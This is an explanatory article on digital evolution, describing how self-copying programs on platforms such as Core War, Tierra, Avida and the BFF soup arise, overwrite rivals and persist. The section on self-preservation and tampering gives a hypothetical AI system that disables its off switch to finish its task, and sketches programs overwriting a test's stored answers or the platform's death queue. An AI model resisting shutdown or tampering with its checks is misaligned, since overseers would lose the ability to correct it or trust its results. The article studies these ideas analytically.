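# Self-preservation and tampering in evolving computer programs: what digital evolution platforms show

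## Programs that share a computer with their rivals

Digital evolution is the study of computer programs that copy themselves, with occasional errors, and compete for memory and processor time inside a simulated computer. It belongs partly to evolutionary biology and partly to artificial life, a field that builds lifelike systems to learn what life in general requires. Ofria and Wilke point out in *Avida* that evolution in nature is extremely slow, so observers and theorists have studied it more than experimenters have. In digital evolution, biologists can run a population of short programs through hundreds of thousands of generations in one experiment and trace the survivors back to their first ancestor, mutation by mutation.

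A self-copying program of this kind is called a digital organism. The virtual computer it runs in, together with that computer's rules, is called the platform. The rules determine which instructions exist, which memory a program may read, run or write, and how a program dies. On some platforms, a program can overwrite its neighbours and itself. Programs there that happen to persist or damage their rivals can become common even if no designer intended it. Whether this bears on AI agents that run on computers they can alter is a separate, harder question.

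### Code and data in one memory

A processor executes machine code, which is a list of numbers in memory that each stand for a simple operation, such as adding two values, copying a value to another address, or jumping to a different part of the list. The instruction pointer, a small store inside the processor, holds the address of the next instruction. The biologist Thomas Ray explains in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* that the processor fetches the instruction at that address, decodes it, executes it, and moves the pointer forward one place. A jump instruction sets the pointer to a different address instead.

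Nothing in the memory marks a number as code or data. A number acts as an instruction if a pointer reaches it, and otherwise it is a value that other instructions can read and change. An instruction that writes to memory can therefore overwrite instructions, including those of its own program.

The shortest example comes from Core War, a 1984 programming game in which two programs fight in a circular memory of 8,000 addresses. One of the game's programs is a single instruction, MOV 0 1, which copies the contents of its own address (offset 0) to the next address (offset 1). If the instruction starts at address 100, it copies itself to 101. The program's execution pointer then advances to 101 and runs the copy, which writes another copy to 102, and so on around the memory. The copies overwrite any rival code in their path, and if the rival's pointer reaches them, it starts running them too.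 The instruction can therefore destroy a rival and take over its execution without containing any reference to other programs.

Ray gives two reasons not to evolve programs in the machine code of a real computer. Self-copying programs that mutate might turn into viruses that are hard to eradicate. The attempt might also well fail, because ordinary machine languages are so brittle that almost any random change to a working program breaks it. A virtual computer deals with the danger, since its programs are only data on the real machine. To reduce the brittleness, Ray designed a language of just 32 instructions. Some versions of Core War's language have only ten operations, but most of those operations include numbers, and when Ray counts the numbers too, there are about 10<sup>11</sup> distinct instructions that a mutation could produce.

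### What natural selection needs

Evolution by natural selection requires variation, inheritance and differential reproduction, in which some variants leave more descendants than others. In *Different Evolutionary Paths to Complexity for Small and Large Populations of Digital Organisms*, LaBar and Adami (2016) explain how Avida, a platform that evolutionary biologists have used extensively, meets all three conditions. Offspring inherit their parent's genome because each program copies its list of instructions into the memory of its offspring. Copying errors produce variation. In their main experiments, each copied instruction has a 1% chance of mutating, and each division carries a smaller chance of inserting or deleting an instruction. Reproduction differs because programs with different instructions generally copy themselves at different speeds.

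LaBar and Adami estimate fitness, the rate at which a program leaves descendants, as

w ≈ merit / replication time

A program's replication time is the number of instructions it must execute to produce one offspring, and its merit sets its share of processor time. A program raises the merit of its line by performing logic operations on numbers that the platform supplies. The experimenter decides how much each operation multiplies merit, from 2 for the simplest to 32 for the hardest. If 100 programs with equal merit share 3,000 executed instructions per time step, each gets 30. If one has merit 2 and the other 99 have merit 1, the first gets 3,000 × 2/101, or about 59, and each of the others gets just under 30. With genomes of the same length, the first program reproduces twice as fast as the others. It could also reproduce faster by copying itself in fewer steps. Nobody sets a program's fitness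 in advance, and the only way to learn it is to run the program.

Tierra, Ray's platform, produces variation more aggressively. It flips random bits throughout memory, about one for every 10,000 instructions executed. It flips more bits during copying, about one for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions moved. It also makes the instructions slightly unreliable, so an operation that should add one occasionally adds two or nothing. Because bits flip throughout memory, every program in Tierra will eventually mutate to death if nothing else kills it first.

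Core War has no built-in source of variation. Its programs can replicate but do not evolve, as *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) notes. To make them evolve, an experimenter has to add mutation and selection from outside, for instance by scoring them on survival.

### Five sets of rules

Coreworld was probably the first serious attempt to make Core War's memory evolve. In *Core-Evolution*, Rasmussen, Feldberg and colleagues (1989) kept the shared circular memory and the ten instructions in their simulator, VENUS, and added noise. When an instruction copies another, the copy may mutate, and new instruction pointers appear at random places. An instruction can reach only addresses within a fixed distance, and it executes only if its neighbourhood holds enough "computational resources", which regrow at a set rate. A pointer dies when it meets a data statement. Runs begin with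 either a random memory containing a single active jump instruction or a hand-written, eight-instruction replicator (a program that makes working copies of itself). There is no external selection. Programs also have no boundaries between them, and Rasmussen and colleagues concede that in such a world it is difficult to distinguish an organism from its environment.

Tierra's memory, which Ray named the soup, holds about 60,000 instructions, and a run starts with one hand-written ancestor of 80 instructions that only copies itself. Ray gave each program write protection, which means that only that program can write in its own block of memory and in one other block, where it builds its offspring. Any program can still read and run another's code.

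Programs in Tierra can reach a neighbour's code because of how the language handles jumps. Each jump is followed by a short pattern of two kinds of do-nothing instruction instead of a numeric address. The system searches outward in both directions for the nearest complementary pattern, so a jump with the pattern 0001 goes to the nearest 1110. The nearest match may well lie inside another program, in which case the pointer moves there and execution continues with that program's code.

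Tierra uses a queue to decide which programs die. Newborn programs join at the bottom, and when the soup is about 80% full, a routine called the reaper starts removing programs from the top. A program moves up one place when it executes an instruction that produces an error, unless the program ahead has made more errors. It moves down if it successfully executes either of two difficult instructions. The reaper takes away a dead program's memory allocation and processor, but the code stays in the soup until something overwrites it.

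In Avida, programs cannot by default read, run or write one another's memory. *Evolution of differentiated expression patterns in digital organisms*, an early Avida paper, describes how each genome sits in the memory of its own virtual processor, with its own instruction pointer and its own buffer for input and output. Programs still compete for space on a grid. An offspring goes into a nearby cell (or any cell, in LaBar and Adami's experiments) and replaces any program already there. In a full population, the occupant's fitness does not affect whether it is replaced. A program also dies if it executes 20 times as many instructions as its genome contains without dividing. *Evolution of genetic organization in digital organisms* distinguishes the intrinsic pressure to self-reproduce from the extrinsic pressure that the researcher imposes by rewarding tasks.

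The newest platforms start without an ancestor program. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) describes a soup of 2<sup>17</sup> (about 131,000) strings, each initially 64 random bytes. Its main language, BFF, has ten instructions, and any other byte does nothing when the pointer reaches it. The system repeatedly picks two strings, joins them end to end, runs the result as a single program for a limited number of steps, then cuts it in half and returns the halves to the soup. The program reads from and writes to the joined string itself, so it can modify itself while it runs, as Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) explain in *BFF*. The platform has no operation for birth or death, and inheritance exists only if some string happens to contain code that copies it over its partner.

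In a variant that restores a test, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026, *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*) use random 32-byte programs in the machine code of the Z80, a real 8-bit microprocessor, and ask each program to evaluate a polynomial. A program that gives correct answers for three sampled inputs goes on to the pairing stage with probability 1 instead of 0.3, minus an optional penalty for slow computation. Passing only improves a program's chance to interact with another program, and its own code must still do the copying.

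| Platform | Who may read, run or overwrite whom | What ends a program | Hand-written first replicator? | Score from the experimenter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core War | Any program may read, run and overwrite any address | Its pointer reaches something that is not executable | People write every program, and some of these copy themselves | The rules reward outlasting the opponent |
| Coreworld | Any instruction may read and overwrite addresses within a fixed radius; pointers run whatever code they meet | Its pointers meet data statements, or other code overwrites it | Optional | No |
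| Tierra | All may read and run any code; each may write only in its own block and its unborn offspring's | The reaper, or accumulated mutations | Yes, 80 instructions | No |
| Avida (default rules) | Each program may read, run and write only its own memory | An offspring takes its cell, or it runs too long without dividing | Yes | Usually: extra processor time for logic operations |
| Random-program soups | During an interaction, two programs may read, run and overwrite each other and themselves | Overwriting, by a partner or by itself | No | Not in BFF; a polynomial test in the Z80 variant |

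The last two columns determine which behaviors count as emergent, meaning neither written into the first programs nor rewarded by the experimenter's score. Copying is not emergent in Tierra, because Ray wrote it into the ancestor, but it would be in BFF. If an Avida lineage evolves a logic operation that the experimenter rewards, the operation is not emergent, however remarkable its evolution may be.

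### Three kinds of self-preservation, three targets of tampering

"Self-preservation" can describe a running program, a lineage or an aim, and it is easy to slide from one to another without noticing.

A running program preserves itself if it keeps executing. In Tierra, a program that makes few errors tends to stay away from the top of the reaper's queue, and so outlives one that makes many. A lineage, meaning a program with its ancestors and descendants, persists if copies keep appearing, whatever happens to the individual programs. In Avida, for example, a newborn program can land in its parent's cell and delete the parent, which ends a running program but leaves the lineage with as many members as before.

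Self-preservation as an aim requires an agent that foresees its own end and acts to prevent it. For example, a warehouse system whose goal is to clear a backlog of orders might disable its off switch after working out that a technician will switch it off at noon. Survival is not part of its goal, but staying on helps it clear the orders. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) lists as an open problem how to get an agent to allow modifications to itself when it has an instrumental incentive like this not to. Nothing in the 80 instructions of Tierra's ancestor represents the future, so the ancestor cannot aim to preserve itself, however long its lineage lasts.

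A claim of tampering should also specify what is tampered with. A program can tamper with another program's code or execution, as when a Core War program overwrites an opponent's instruction with a zero and the opponent halts. Reading or running a neighbour's code is not tampering, because it leaves the neighbour unchanged. A parasite (a program that can reproduce only by using another's code or processor time) therefore tampers if it takes the processor time, but not if it only uses the code.

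A program may instead tamper with the test used to judge it. Suppose a platform kept the correct values of its polynomial in memory that the programs could write to. A program could replace those values with its own output and pass every time without computing the polynomial. Finally, a program may tamper with the platform itself. If a Tierra program could write to the reaper's queue, it could put itself at the bottom and stay there. Moving down the queue by executing difficult instructions correctly is not tampering, because Ray's rules provide for it.

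### Agents made of the same stuff as their world

An embedded agent is part of the environment it acts on, so outside influences or its own actions can change its code and memory. Demski and Garrabrant introduce the idea with two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game that he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller, and nothing in the game can change his brain. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to influence and has no controller. She is too small to hold a full model of a world that contains her, and that world can alter her as it can alter anything else in it.

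Most formal theories of rational action describe Alexei. The standard example is AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a learning agent. It considers every computable environment, gives a weight of 2<sup>−ℓ</sup> to one that a program of length ℓ generates, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. AIXI is uncomputable, so it could not exist inside any of the environments it considers. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) tries to formalize and prove the common complaints about AIXI as a model of embedded agency.

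Demski and Garrabrant list four characteristics of an embedded agent. It has no well-defined input and output channels, it is smaller than its environment, it can reason about itself and improve itself, and it is made of parts similar to those of the environment. A BFF program has three of these almost trivially. Instead of input and output streams, the language has instructions that copy bytes from one place on the tape to another. The program takes up 64 bytes of a soup of more than eight million. Like everything around it, it is made of bytes, and a partner's code can rewrite any of them.

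These programs do not reason, so they are a very simple instance, and "agent" is a loose word for them. Tierra's ancestor comes closest to reasoning, though only modestly. Before copying itself, it searches for the patterns that mark its beginning and end, then subtracts one address from the other to find its length. Avida's programs are more like Alexei because they have private memory and a dedicated channel for input and output, but unlike him they can be replaced by a neighbour's offspring.

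## How self-copying programs arise from random code

Tierra and Avida both start with a hand-written program that copies itself, so neither can show how copying first arises. A few other platforms start with random code, so any copying that appears there is emergent, as is anything the copies then do to their neighbours.

In 1953, Nils Aall Barricelli ran the oldest known experiments with artificial organisms, in which numbers spread along a row of 512 memory cells, as Ashford, Cvjetko and colleagues recount in *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026). The rules of his platform did the copying, and it is much harder to get programs that copy themselves with their own code.

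### Coreworld and Amoeba

In some runs of Coreworld, Rasmussen and colleagues planted a known replicator, an eight-instruction Core War program named MICE. MICE and every other human-written program they tried died out. One changed instruction or stray pointer running through the code was enough to break it.

Damaged copies of the program MICE turned out to matter more than the intact program. MICE contains a short copying loop, which often kept running in damaged copies and wrote the same instruction repeatedly until whole stretches of the memory were identical. The repeated instruction varied by chance. One run ended with 2,859 compare instructions in a memory of 3,584 addresses. Another had 1,323 copies of ADD and only 78 of the 220 possible pointers still active.

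In the runs that went furthest, two instructions came to dominate the memory together. MOV copies an instruction to another address, and SPL splits a pointer in two, so that code at a second address also starts running. A dense mixture of them sustains itself, because the MOVs copy both MOVs and SPLs while the SPLs supply the pointers that run them. After about 100,000 updates, one run's memory contained more than 800 of each. The mixture expands and alters the code it reaches, but it never copies itself exactly. Because no single instruction is essential, noise that destroys the self-copying program MICE hardly affects the mixture.

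The runs that produced the mixture began with a planted program, MICE, so they do not quite show order arising from random code. Rasmussen and colleagues believed that a random memory with a biased mix of instructions would have worked equally well. Their runs without a planted program mostly settled into simple loops and pointers stuck in place.

Andrew Pargellis of Bell Laboratories had more success starting from random code, using a platform called Amoeba. *Modelling of abiogenesis* (Tyler, 1996) quotes a *New Scientist* report on the first version, which had 1,000 memory slots. Pargellis filled 700 of them with random strings of up to 25 instructions, drawn from a set of 16. As the computer ran this code, it occasionally moved pieces between slots, and some of these accidents produced strings that could copy themselves.

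A later version had 32 instructions, chosen so that a random string would need nine essential ones to replicate. *Spontaneous Generation and Colony Formation in the Amoeba World* (2000) reports colonies whose members had only seven. A lone program needs instructions that keep its instruction pointer within its own code, but members of a colony share pointers with their neighbours, so they don't need these. If all 32 instructions are equally likely, each one a replicator can drop makes a given arrangement 32 times more probable, so dropping two makes it about 1,000 times more probable.

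*Self-Replicators Emerge from a Self-Organizing Prebiotic Computer World* (Greenbaum and Pargellis, 2017) describes how replicators arise in stages in Amoeba, a platform with no write protection. Some instructions first become more common than others. Short blocks of instructions then spread through the memory, and eventually a few of these blocks combine into a program that copies itself.

### A soup of 131,072 random programs

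The 2024 BFF experiment by Agüera y Arcas and colleagues has very few rules and starts with no hand-written program. Only ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions, so an average program of 64 random bytes has two or three instructions scattered among about sixty bytes that do nothing.

In each epoch, or round, the system joins random pairs of programs into 128-byte memories and sets the instruction pointer, read head and write head to address 0. A run stops if the pointer reaches an unmatched bracket, or after it has read 8,192 characters. Both halves then return to the soup with any changes the run made. Apart from a low rate of mutation, nothing else changes the soup, so a long sequence of bytes can become common only if running code keeps copying it over other bytes.

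One replicator from these runs begins with eight instructions, `[ [ { . > ] - ]`, and ends with the same eight in reverse order. The code between them does nothing. When this program is the first of a pair, its first pass goes as follows.

| Address | Instruction | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | `[` and `[` | Each would skip ahead if the byte under the read head were zero. It is not, so the pointer moves on |
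| 2 | `{` | The write head steps back from address 0 and wraps round to 127, the last byte of the partner |
| 3 | `.` | The byte under the read head (address 0) overwrites the byte under the write head (address 127) |
| 4 | `>` | The read head moves forward to address 1 |
| 5 | `]` | The byte under the read head is not zero, so the pointer jumps back to the inner `[` |
| 6 and 7 | `-` and `]` | The pointer gets here only if the byte under the read head is zero |

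The next pass copies address 1 to address 126, the one after that copies 2 to 125, and after 64 passes the partner holds the whole program back to front. Because the program reads the same in both directions, the reversed copy is identical to the original. The loop then continues, with the read head moving into the partner and the write head moving back into the original, but each byte it writes is the same as the byte already there, so the extra passes do no damage.

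What the partner contained makes no difference. The loop simply writes over it, and a partner full of working code disappears exactly as a partner full of noise does. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues write the event like a chemical reaction, in which S is the replicator and F is "food":

S + F → 2 S

The order of the pair matters, though. If the replicator comes second, the partner's code runs first and may break it. Even a partner with no instructions can destroy the replicator. The pointer passes through the partner and reaches the replicator's loop with both heads still at address 0. The loop then copies the partner's bytes over the replicator until it overwrites part of its own code and breaks.

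### Zero-poisoning

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues followed one run by giving every byte in the soup a tag that recorded where and when it first appeared. When an instruction copied a byte, the tag went with it. The run started with about 8 million distinct tags. In a soup where no replicator takes over, accidental copying slowly reduces the number of distinct tags to about 3 million, where it stays. When a replicator takes over, the number collapses, because most bytes in the soup then descend from a few original bytes.

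The first replicator in this run appeared around epoch 2,355, but it couldn't tolerate zeros, which kept it from taking over the soup. In BFF, a closing bracket sends the pointer back only if the byte under the read head is not zero, so a single zero in the material being copied ends a simple loop early. After a period the experimenters call "zero-poisoning", a new family of replicators took over.

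The two instructions at addresses 6 and 7 of the eight-instruction replicator above get round this problem. If the read head reaches a zero, the inner loop ends and the pointer moves on to `-`, which subtracts one. A byte cannot be negative, so zero becomes 255. Because the byte is no longer zero, the outer bracket sends the pointer back to the start, and copying resumes. This works like a repair routine, but nobody wrote it and no score rewarded it. In a soup with many zeros, programs whose loops stop at them leave fewer copies.

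### How often a replicator takes over

To compare thousands of runs, the experimenters used a measure that jumps when copies fill the soup. They calculated the soup's Shannon entropy, which measures how varied the individual bytes are, and subtracted the soup's compressed size, in bits per byte. Random bytes have the maximum entropy of 8 bits per byte and do not compress, so the difference is about zero. If the soup instead consists of copies of one program whose 64 bytes all differ, the entropy is still 6 bits per byte, but the soup compresses to almost nothing, so the difference is close to 6.

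With this measure, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues compared four conditions, with 1,000 runs of each.

| Starting soup | Length of run | Runs in which replicators took over |
|---|---|---|
| Random, with a mutation rate of 0.024% | 16,000 epochs | 40% |
| Random, with no mutation and a fixed sequence of pairings | 16,000 epochs | About 50% |
| Random, with mutation | 128 epochs | 3 in 1,000 |
| Random, plus one working replicator | 128 epochs | 22% |

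The short runs tested whether the initial random programs already included replicators. In a soup where any program can meet any other, 128 epochs are enough for a replicator to take over, since 17 doublings turn one program into 131,072. Replicators took over only 3 soups in 1,000 in that time, so luck in the initial bytes explains very little. Replicators also arose in the runs without mutation, so mutation is not necessary. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arise mostly because programs modify themselves and each other.

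The planted replicators show a weakness in that argument. Even working replicators fail to take over within the time allowed almost four times in five. Counting only takeovers misses every replicator that appeared and was then overwritten, so it cannot separate how often replicators arise from how often they spread.

### Finding replicators and spreading them

In July 2026, Knierim and colleagues, a group that includes two of the original experimenters, separated the two questions. They built a detector for single replicators. It puts a program next to random noise, runs the pair, puts whatever is now in the second half next to fresh noise, and continues this way for five generations. It repeats the whole chain several times with different noise. The program counts as a replicator if at least 48 of the 64 bytes are consistently preserved.

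The researchers then counted how many programs they had to test before the first replicator appeared. In a BFF soup, the average was 5 million. They compared this with methods in which programs never interact. In the simplest, a computer draws 64 new random bytes for each test. In the others, it keeps a population of programs and gives each byte a small chance of changing between tests. This is closer to what happens in the soup, where an interaction changes only about 1% to 2% of the bytes until replicators begin to spread.

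| How the computer draws new bytes | Entirely new program each time | Each byte changes with probability 1/50 | Each byte changes with probability 1/100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 256 values equally likely | 29 million | 200 million | 440 million |
| In the proportions that a BFF soup writes shortly before a takeover | 1.7 million | 10 million | 19 million |
| Half instructions, half idle bytes | 450,000 | 2.1 million | 4.1 million |
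| The same, with the value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 | 520,000 | 990,000 |

The best method needed 94,000 programs, while the soup needed 5 million. The value 64 helps because it makes it easier for the two heads to start exactly 64 addresses apart, at matching places in the two programs, so a copying loop doesn't have to line them up first.

When all byte values are equally likely, the soup finds replicators about six times faster than drawing new programs does, and far faster than mutation. Interaction therefore helps to find replicators, partly because it changes which bytes are common. Drawing new programs from the soup's altered mix takes only 1.7 million tests. But a person who knows which bytes are instructions can write down a much better mix in one line, which makes interaction unnecessary. Knierim and colleagues conclude that interaction in BFF is not an unusually powerful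 way to search. Their results support this, although the fastest methods use knowledge of the language that the soup lacks.

They also tested whether replicators have to build up from smaller copied pieces. They define a merger as a loop copying bytes side by side that no loop had copied together before. They cancelled any interaction that would have stacked mergers on earlier mergers beyond a set depth. Replicators still appeared, but somewhat later. In the most extreme version, they forbade copying, so programs could change bytes only by adding or subtracting one. Even then, 40% of runs produced a replicator within 50 million epochs.

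However, none of these restricted soups filled with copies. Random change is enough to produce a replicator, but a takeover requires programs that can write on one another. The 2024 result therefore still holds for how replicators spread, but interaction matters less to the origin of the first replicator than that result suggested.

### Why the language matters

How soon replicators appear depends heavily on how short they can be. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also built soups in a version of Forth, a language in which instructions work on a stack of numbers. In their version, a single byte can copy itself onto the first byte of its partner. Longer replicators build on this one, and replicators took over almost every run within 1,000 epochs.

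SUBLEQ, at the other extreme, has a single instruction, which subtracts one number from another and jumps to a new address if the result is zero or less. In principle, that is enough to compute anything a computer can. But the shortest replicator the experimenters managed to write in it takes 60 bytes, or 25 in a variant they designed to make copying easier. These replicators often took over quickly when planted in the soup, but a soup that started with only random bytes was still almost uniformly random after billions of executions.

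This is unsurprising, because the chance that 25 random bytes match one particular sequence is 256<sup>−25</sup>, or about 1 in 10<sup>60</sup>. Many other sequences would presumably work too, but there would have to be an extraordinary number of them to make a match likely. In the BFF dialect that Knierim and colleagues used, by contrast, about one random program in 29 million is a replicator. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues expect that length is not the only factor. In SUBLEQ, nothing shifts the mix of bytes away from randomness.

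SUBLEQ replicators exist but are too rare to find. In *Self-replication and Computational Universality*, Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová (2025) prove that a system can be capable of running any computation and still contain no replicators except trivial ones. Their example is a row of cells with many small computers moving along it. Each computer marks the cells it visits, and any other computer that reaches a marked cell halts immediately. Every computer can work in its own territory, but no information passes between territories, so nothing can multiply. This restriction is more extreme than Tierra's write protection, which still lets a program write in one block outside its own.

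In a further experiment, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues replaced the separate programs with a single tape of 65,536 bytes, filled with code in another version of Forth. Eight processes repeatedly picked a random address and ran the code from there, for up to 1,000 instructions or until an error. Within seconds, crude replicators filled small areas with copies. After about a minute, or 180 billion instructions, a kind of replicator appeared that could take over the whole tape.

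These replicators typically had a long stretch of useless code, or padding, at the front and a short copying loop at the end, probably because a process can start anywhere. A process that starts in the middle of the loop usually causes an error and makes no copies, but one that starts in the padding runs harmlessly forward and enters the loop at the right place. However, padding also makes a program longer and therefore slower to copy. Some runs instead produced very short replicators that hardly changed afterwards.

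### From one way of copying to another

The Z80 soup used by Cicala and colleagues also tests its programs. It has 524,288 random programs of 32 bytes on 32 separate grids, each with its own polynomial. In each epoch, every program has a 1 in 64 chance of having one byte changed to a random value. In the validation step that follows, the system runs a program on its own, next to 32 empty bytes, with an input between 0 and 15 in one of the processor's registers (small stores for single numbers). After at most 512 instructions, it reads the answer from another register.

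For a program that passes, the penalty for slow computation lowers the probability of meeting a partner from 1 to

p = 1 − 0.3 × k / 512

where k is the average number of instructions it ran per input. The partner is usually a neighbour on the same grid, and in 5% of cases it is any program from any grid. The penalty led many programs to halt early.

The first replicators to spread were a type that Cicala and colleagues call Load–Push. A "load" instruction puts two bytes into a register, and a "push" instruction writes them onto the stack, a working area that starts at the end of the memory and grows backwards. In a joined pair, the end of the memory belongs to the partner, so every push overwrites two of the partner's bytes. Without a loop, a full copy takes a chain of loads and pushes that fills all 32 bytes of the program.

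As Load–Push programs spread, the number of solved polynomials fell, because these programs had no room for arithmetic and overwrote programs that had room for it. They were later replaced by programs that used LDIR, a single Z80 instruction that copies a whole block of memory. A program needs only four bytes to use it: two to set the destination to the start of the partner, and two for LDIR. This leaves the other 28 bytes free, and the number of solved polynomials rose again as LDIR programs spread.

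When Cicala and colleagues removed the validation test, LDIR programs still replaced Load–Push programs, but more slowly. Without the test, every program met a partner whenever it had the chance, so more copying took place. The slower replacement is therefore fairly strong evidence that the test sped up the change. The experimenters then disabled LDIR and two related instructions. With the test, the population evolved a substitute, a loop around LDD, an instruction that copies one byte at a time. Without the test, LDD programs had not fully taken over after 10 million epochs.

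Cicala and colleagues suspected that LDIR programs win, even though nobody tests for arithmetic, because of their mutational robustness, the share of random changes that leave a program working as before. They took a standard program of each type, changed one random byte, let the program run next to an empty partner, and repeated this for one, four or eight rounds. A trial succeeded if the last round produced an exact copy of the program as it was at that point. They ran 100 trials for each combination of type and number of rounds. LDIR programs succeeded most often, followed by LDD and then Load–Push programs, whatever the number of rounds. The difference between LDD and Load–Push programs was barely significant after eight rounds.

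Counting the bytes that matter for copying predicts the same order. The standard LDIR program has four, so one random change misses them 28 times in 32. The LDD program has eleven, so a change misses them 21 times in 32. In a Load–Push program, every byte is part of the chain. The bytes that LDIR leaves free can hold arithmetic, but many mutations also land there without harming copying.

### What persists

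In these soups, a replicator's sequence persists as long as copies of it appear at least as fast as other code erases them. The running program is the wrong place to look for self-preservation, because a BFF run ends after at most 8,192 characters and a program gains nothing by running longer once its copy is complete. Another program can also overwrite the original 64 bytes in the next epoch, but if that program is a copy of the same replicator, the overwriting changes nothing.

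Cicala and colleagues note that a program that cannot copy itself will eventually be overwritten by one that can, however well it solves its polynomial. Having to copy itself also leaves a program less space for the task and makes it less reliable at it. In their control version, where the system did the copying, programs solved the quadratic polynomials in more than 96% of runs on average, compared with roughly 50% to 60% when they had to copy themselves. For the cubic polynomials, the figures were 21% to 31% in the control version and 4% to 7% with self-copying.

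In BFF and the Z80 soups, copying is always tampering, because there is no free memory and each new copy must replace part or all of another program. This happens even though the replicators contain no code for recognising or attacking rivals. In Tierra, by contrast, a parent can build its offspring in free memory.

Jha, Cicala and colleagues (2026) show in *Tapes Together Strong* that even programs they label cooperative reproduce by overwriting their partners. In their Z80 soup, both members of a pair run at the same time, every instruction uses a unit of energy, and the program with more energy runs faster. A STEAL instruction takes energy from the partner but wastes a fifth of it. Stealing gives an immediate advantage, yet it became rare even when the system paired programs at random, because pairs that steal from each other soon run too slowly to copy reliably. The cooperative programs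 are the ones that do not steal while they replicate. In one recorded run, such a program used its greater speed to stop a stealing partner halfway through and replace its code.

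## Core War: programs selected for staying alive

Core War programs win by persisting, whereas no score in the BFF soup rewarded persistence. Researchers who evolve programs for Core War breed from the winners, so the experimenter's score rewards both survival and attack, and neither is emergent in these experiments. The score doesn't specify how a program should survive, though, so the methods that evolve can still be informative.

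### How a program dies

Players call their programs warriors and write them in Redcode, a simplified machine language. At the start of a battle, the simulator loads the warriors at random places in the circular memory. No warrior contains its rival's address, or even its own, because Redcode instructions can only give addresses as distances forwards or backwards from themselves. The warriors take turns running one instruction each. The simulator removes a warrior's pointer if it reaches a DAT, an instruction that holds data and cannot run. If both warriors are still running when time is up, the battle is a draw.

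In the original game each warrior had one pointer, so executing a single DAT instruction killed it. In *A Core War bestiary of viruses, worms and other threats* (1985), A. K. Dewdney, who created the game with David Jones, added SPL, an instruction that splits a pointer in two. Each pointer is then a separate process, and a warrior lives until its last process dies.

Under Dewdney's rules, warriors alternate turns, and each runs one of its processes per turn. If warrior A has three processes and warrior B has two, the order is A1, B1, A2, B2, A3, B1 and so on. Splitting therefore gives a warrior no extra computing time. With 100 processes, each one runs only once in every 100 of the warrior's turns. Dewdney chose this rule over one that gave every process a turn in each round, because that would have favoured unlimited multiplication. Extra processes make a warrior slower but harder to kill,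 and much of the game's strategy follows from this trade-off.

### A copier and a bomber

Imp is the one-line program MOV 0 1, which copies itself forward through memory. A rival whose pointer starts running Imp's copies is still alive, because the rules count processes and its process is still running. Both warriors then run the same instruction, and neither ever reaches a DAT. Andersen writes in *The Garden* (2001) that imps "cannot win, but frequently tie". A warrior can therefore lose every instruction it started with and still count as alive under the game's rules. The reverse happens in the BFF soup, where a sequence persists although each run ends quickly.

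Dwarf is a simple bomber. Corewar Docs' *Warriors* gives a modern version with four instructions, shown here at addresses 0 to 3.

| Address | Instruction | What happens on the first pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ADD #4, 3 | Adds 4 to the second number in the DAT three addresses ahead, which changes from 0 to 4 |
| 1 | MOV 2, @2 | Copies that DAT. The @ sign means that the DAT's own number gives the destination, counted from the DAT, so the copy lands at 3 + 4 = 7 |
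| 2 | JMP -2 | Sends the pointer back to address 0 |
| 3 | DAT #0, #0 | Never runs. It serves as both the counter and the bomb |

The next bomb lands at address 11, the one after at 15, and so on. After 2,000 passes, or 6,000 turns, Dwarf has put a DAT at every fourth address in memory. Any rival that stays in one place and occupies four or more addresses has taken at least one hit by then, though a hit on an instruction it no longer needs does no harm.

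Dwarf never bombs its own three working instructions, but it has no code for avoiding itself. It survives because 4 divides 8,000 exactly, so after a full circuit the next bomb lands on the DAT at address 3, where it changes nothing. In a memory of 8,001 addresses, the same bomb would land on the jump at address 2, and Dwarf would die on its next turn.

### Bombing, copying and scanning

Most warriors use one of three strategies or a mixture of them. Corewar Docs' *Strategies* describes how the strategies beat one another in a cycle, like rock, paper and scissors.

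Bombers such as Dwarf are the rock. They are short and fast, and they drop DATs without looking for a target. Replicators are the paper. They copy themselves around the memory and use SPL to start a process in each copy. MICE, which died out when Rasmussen and colleagues planted it in Coreworld, is a replicator. In Core War, where instructions do not mutate, it won the first tournament (*A program called MICE nibbles its way to victory*).

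Replicators tend to beat bombers because a bomb kills only the processes that execute it. The surviving copies then run faster, since fewer processes share the warrior's turns, and eventually one of them overwrites the bomber.

A scanner, the scissors of Core War, checks addresses at regular intervals for anything other than the blank DATs that fill unused memory. When it finds something, it usually writes SPL instructions there first. A replicator that executes these starts producing processes that do nothing except split again. Suppose it had 20 working processes, each running once every 20 turns. With 1,980 useless processes added, each working process runs once every 2,000 turns. The replicator is still alive, but it copies itself 100 times more slowly, which gives the scanner time to cover the memory with DATs.

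Scanners do badly against bombers, partly because their length makes them large targets. The bombs also work as decoys. Dwarf's bombs contain its running count, so they are not blank, and a simple scanner attacks them as if they were a rival's code.

Because of this cycle, which warrior is best depends on the opponents it faces. The warriors an experimenter gets by selecting on score therefore also depend on the opponents used to measure it.

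### Breeding warriors from random code

The earliest of these experiments, *Core Wars Genetics* (Perry, 1991), started with 1,000 random programs of up to 64 instructions. Each fought the same set of human-written warriors, earning three points for a win and one for a tie. The best tenth became parents, and each offspring combined instructions from two of them, with occasional mutations. In a typical run, the share of battles won rose from 0.2% in the random population to 21.1% after ten generations.

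Wins against one human-written opponent, QUARTER2, rose from 2 to 549, while wins against another, WANG1, rose only from 3 to 24. Some warriors evolved to bomb the memory with DATs. Others ran a single instruction in an endless loop, which kept them alive but did not harm their opponents. One short-lived type scattered imps around the memory and killed them when they came back to its own code. Perry entered two evolved warriors in the 1990 international tournament, where they finished 12th and 16th of 26 finalists.

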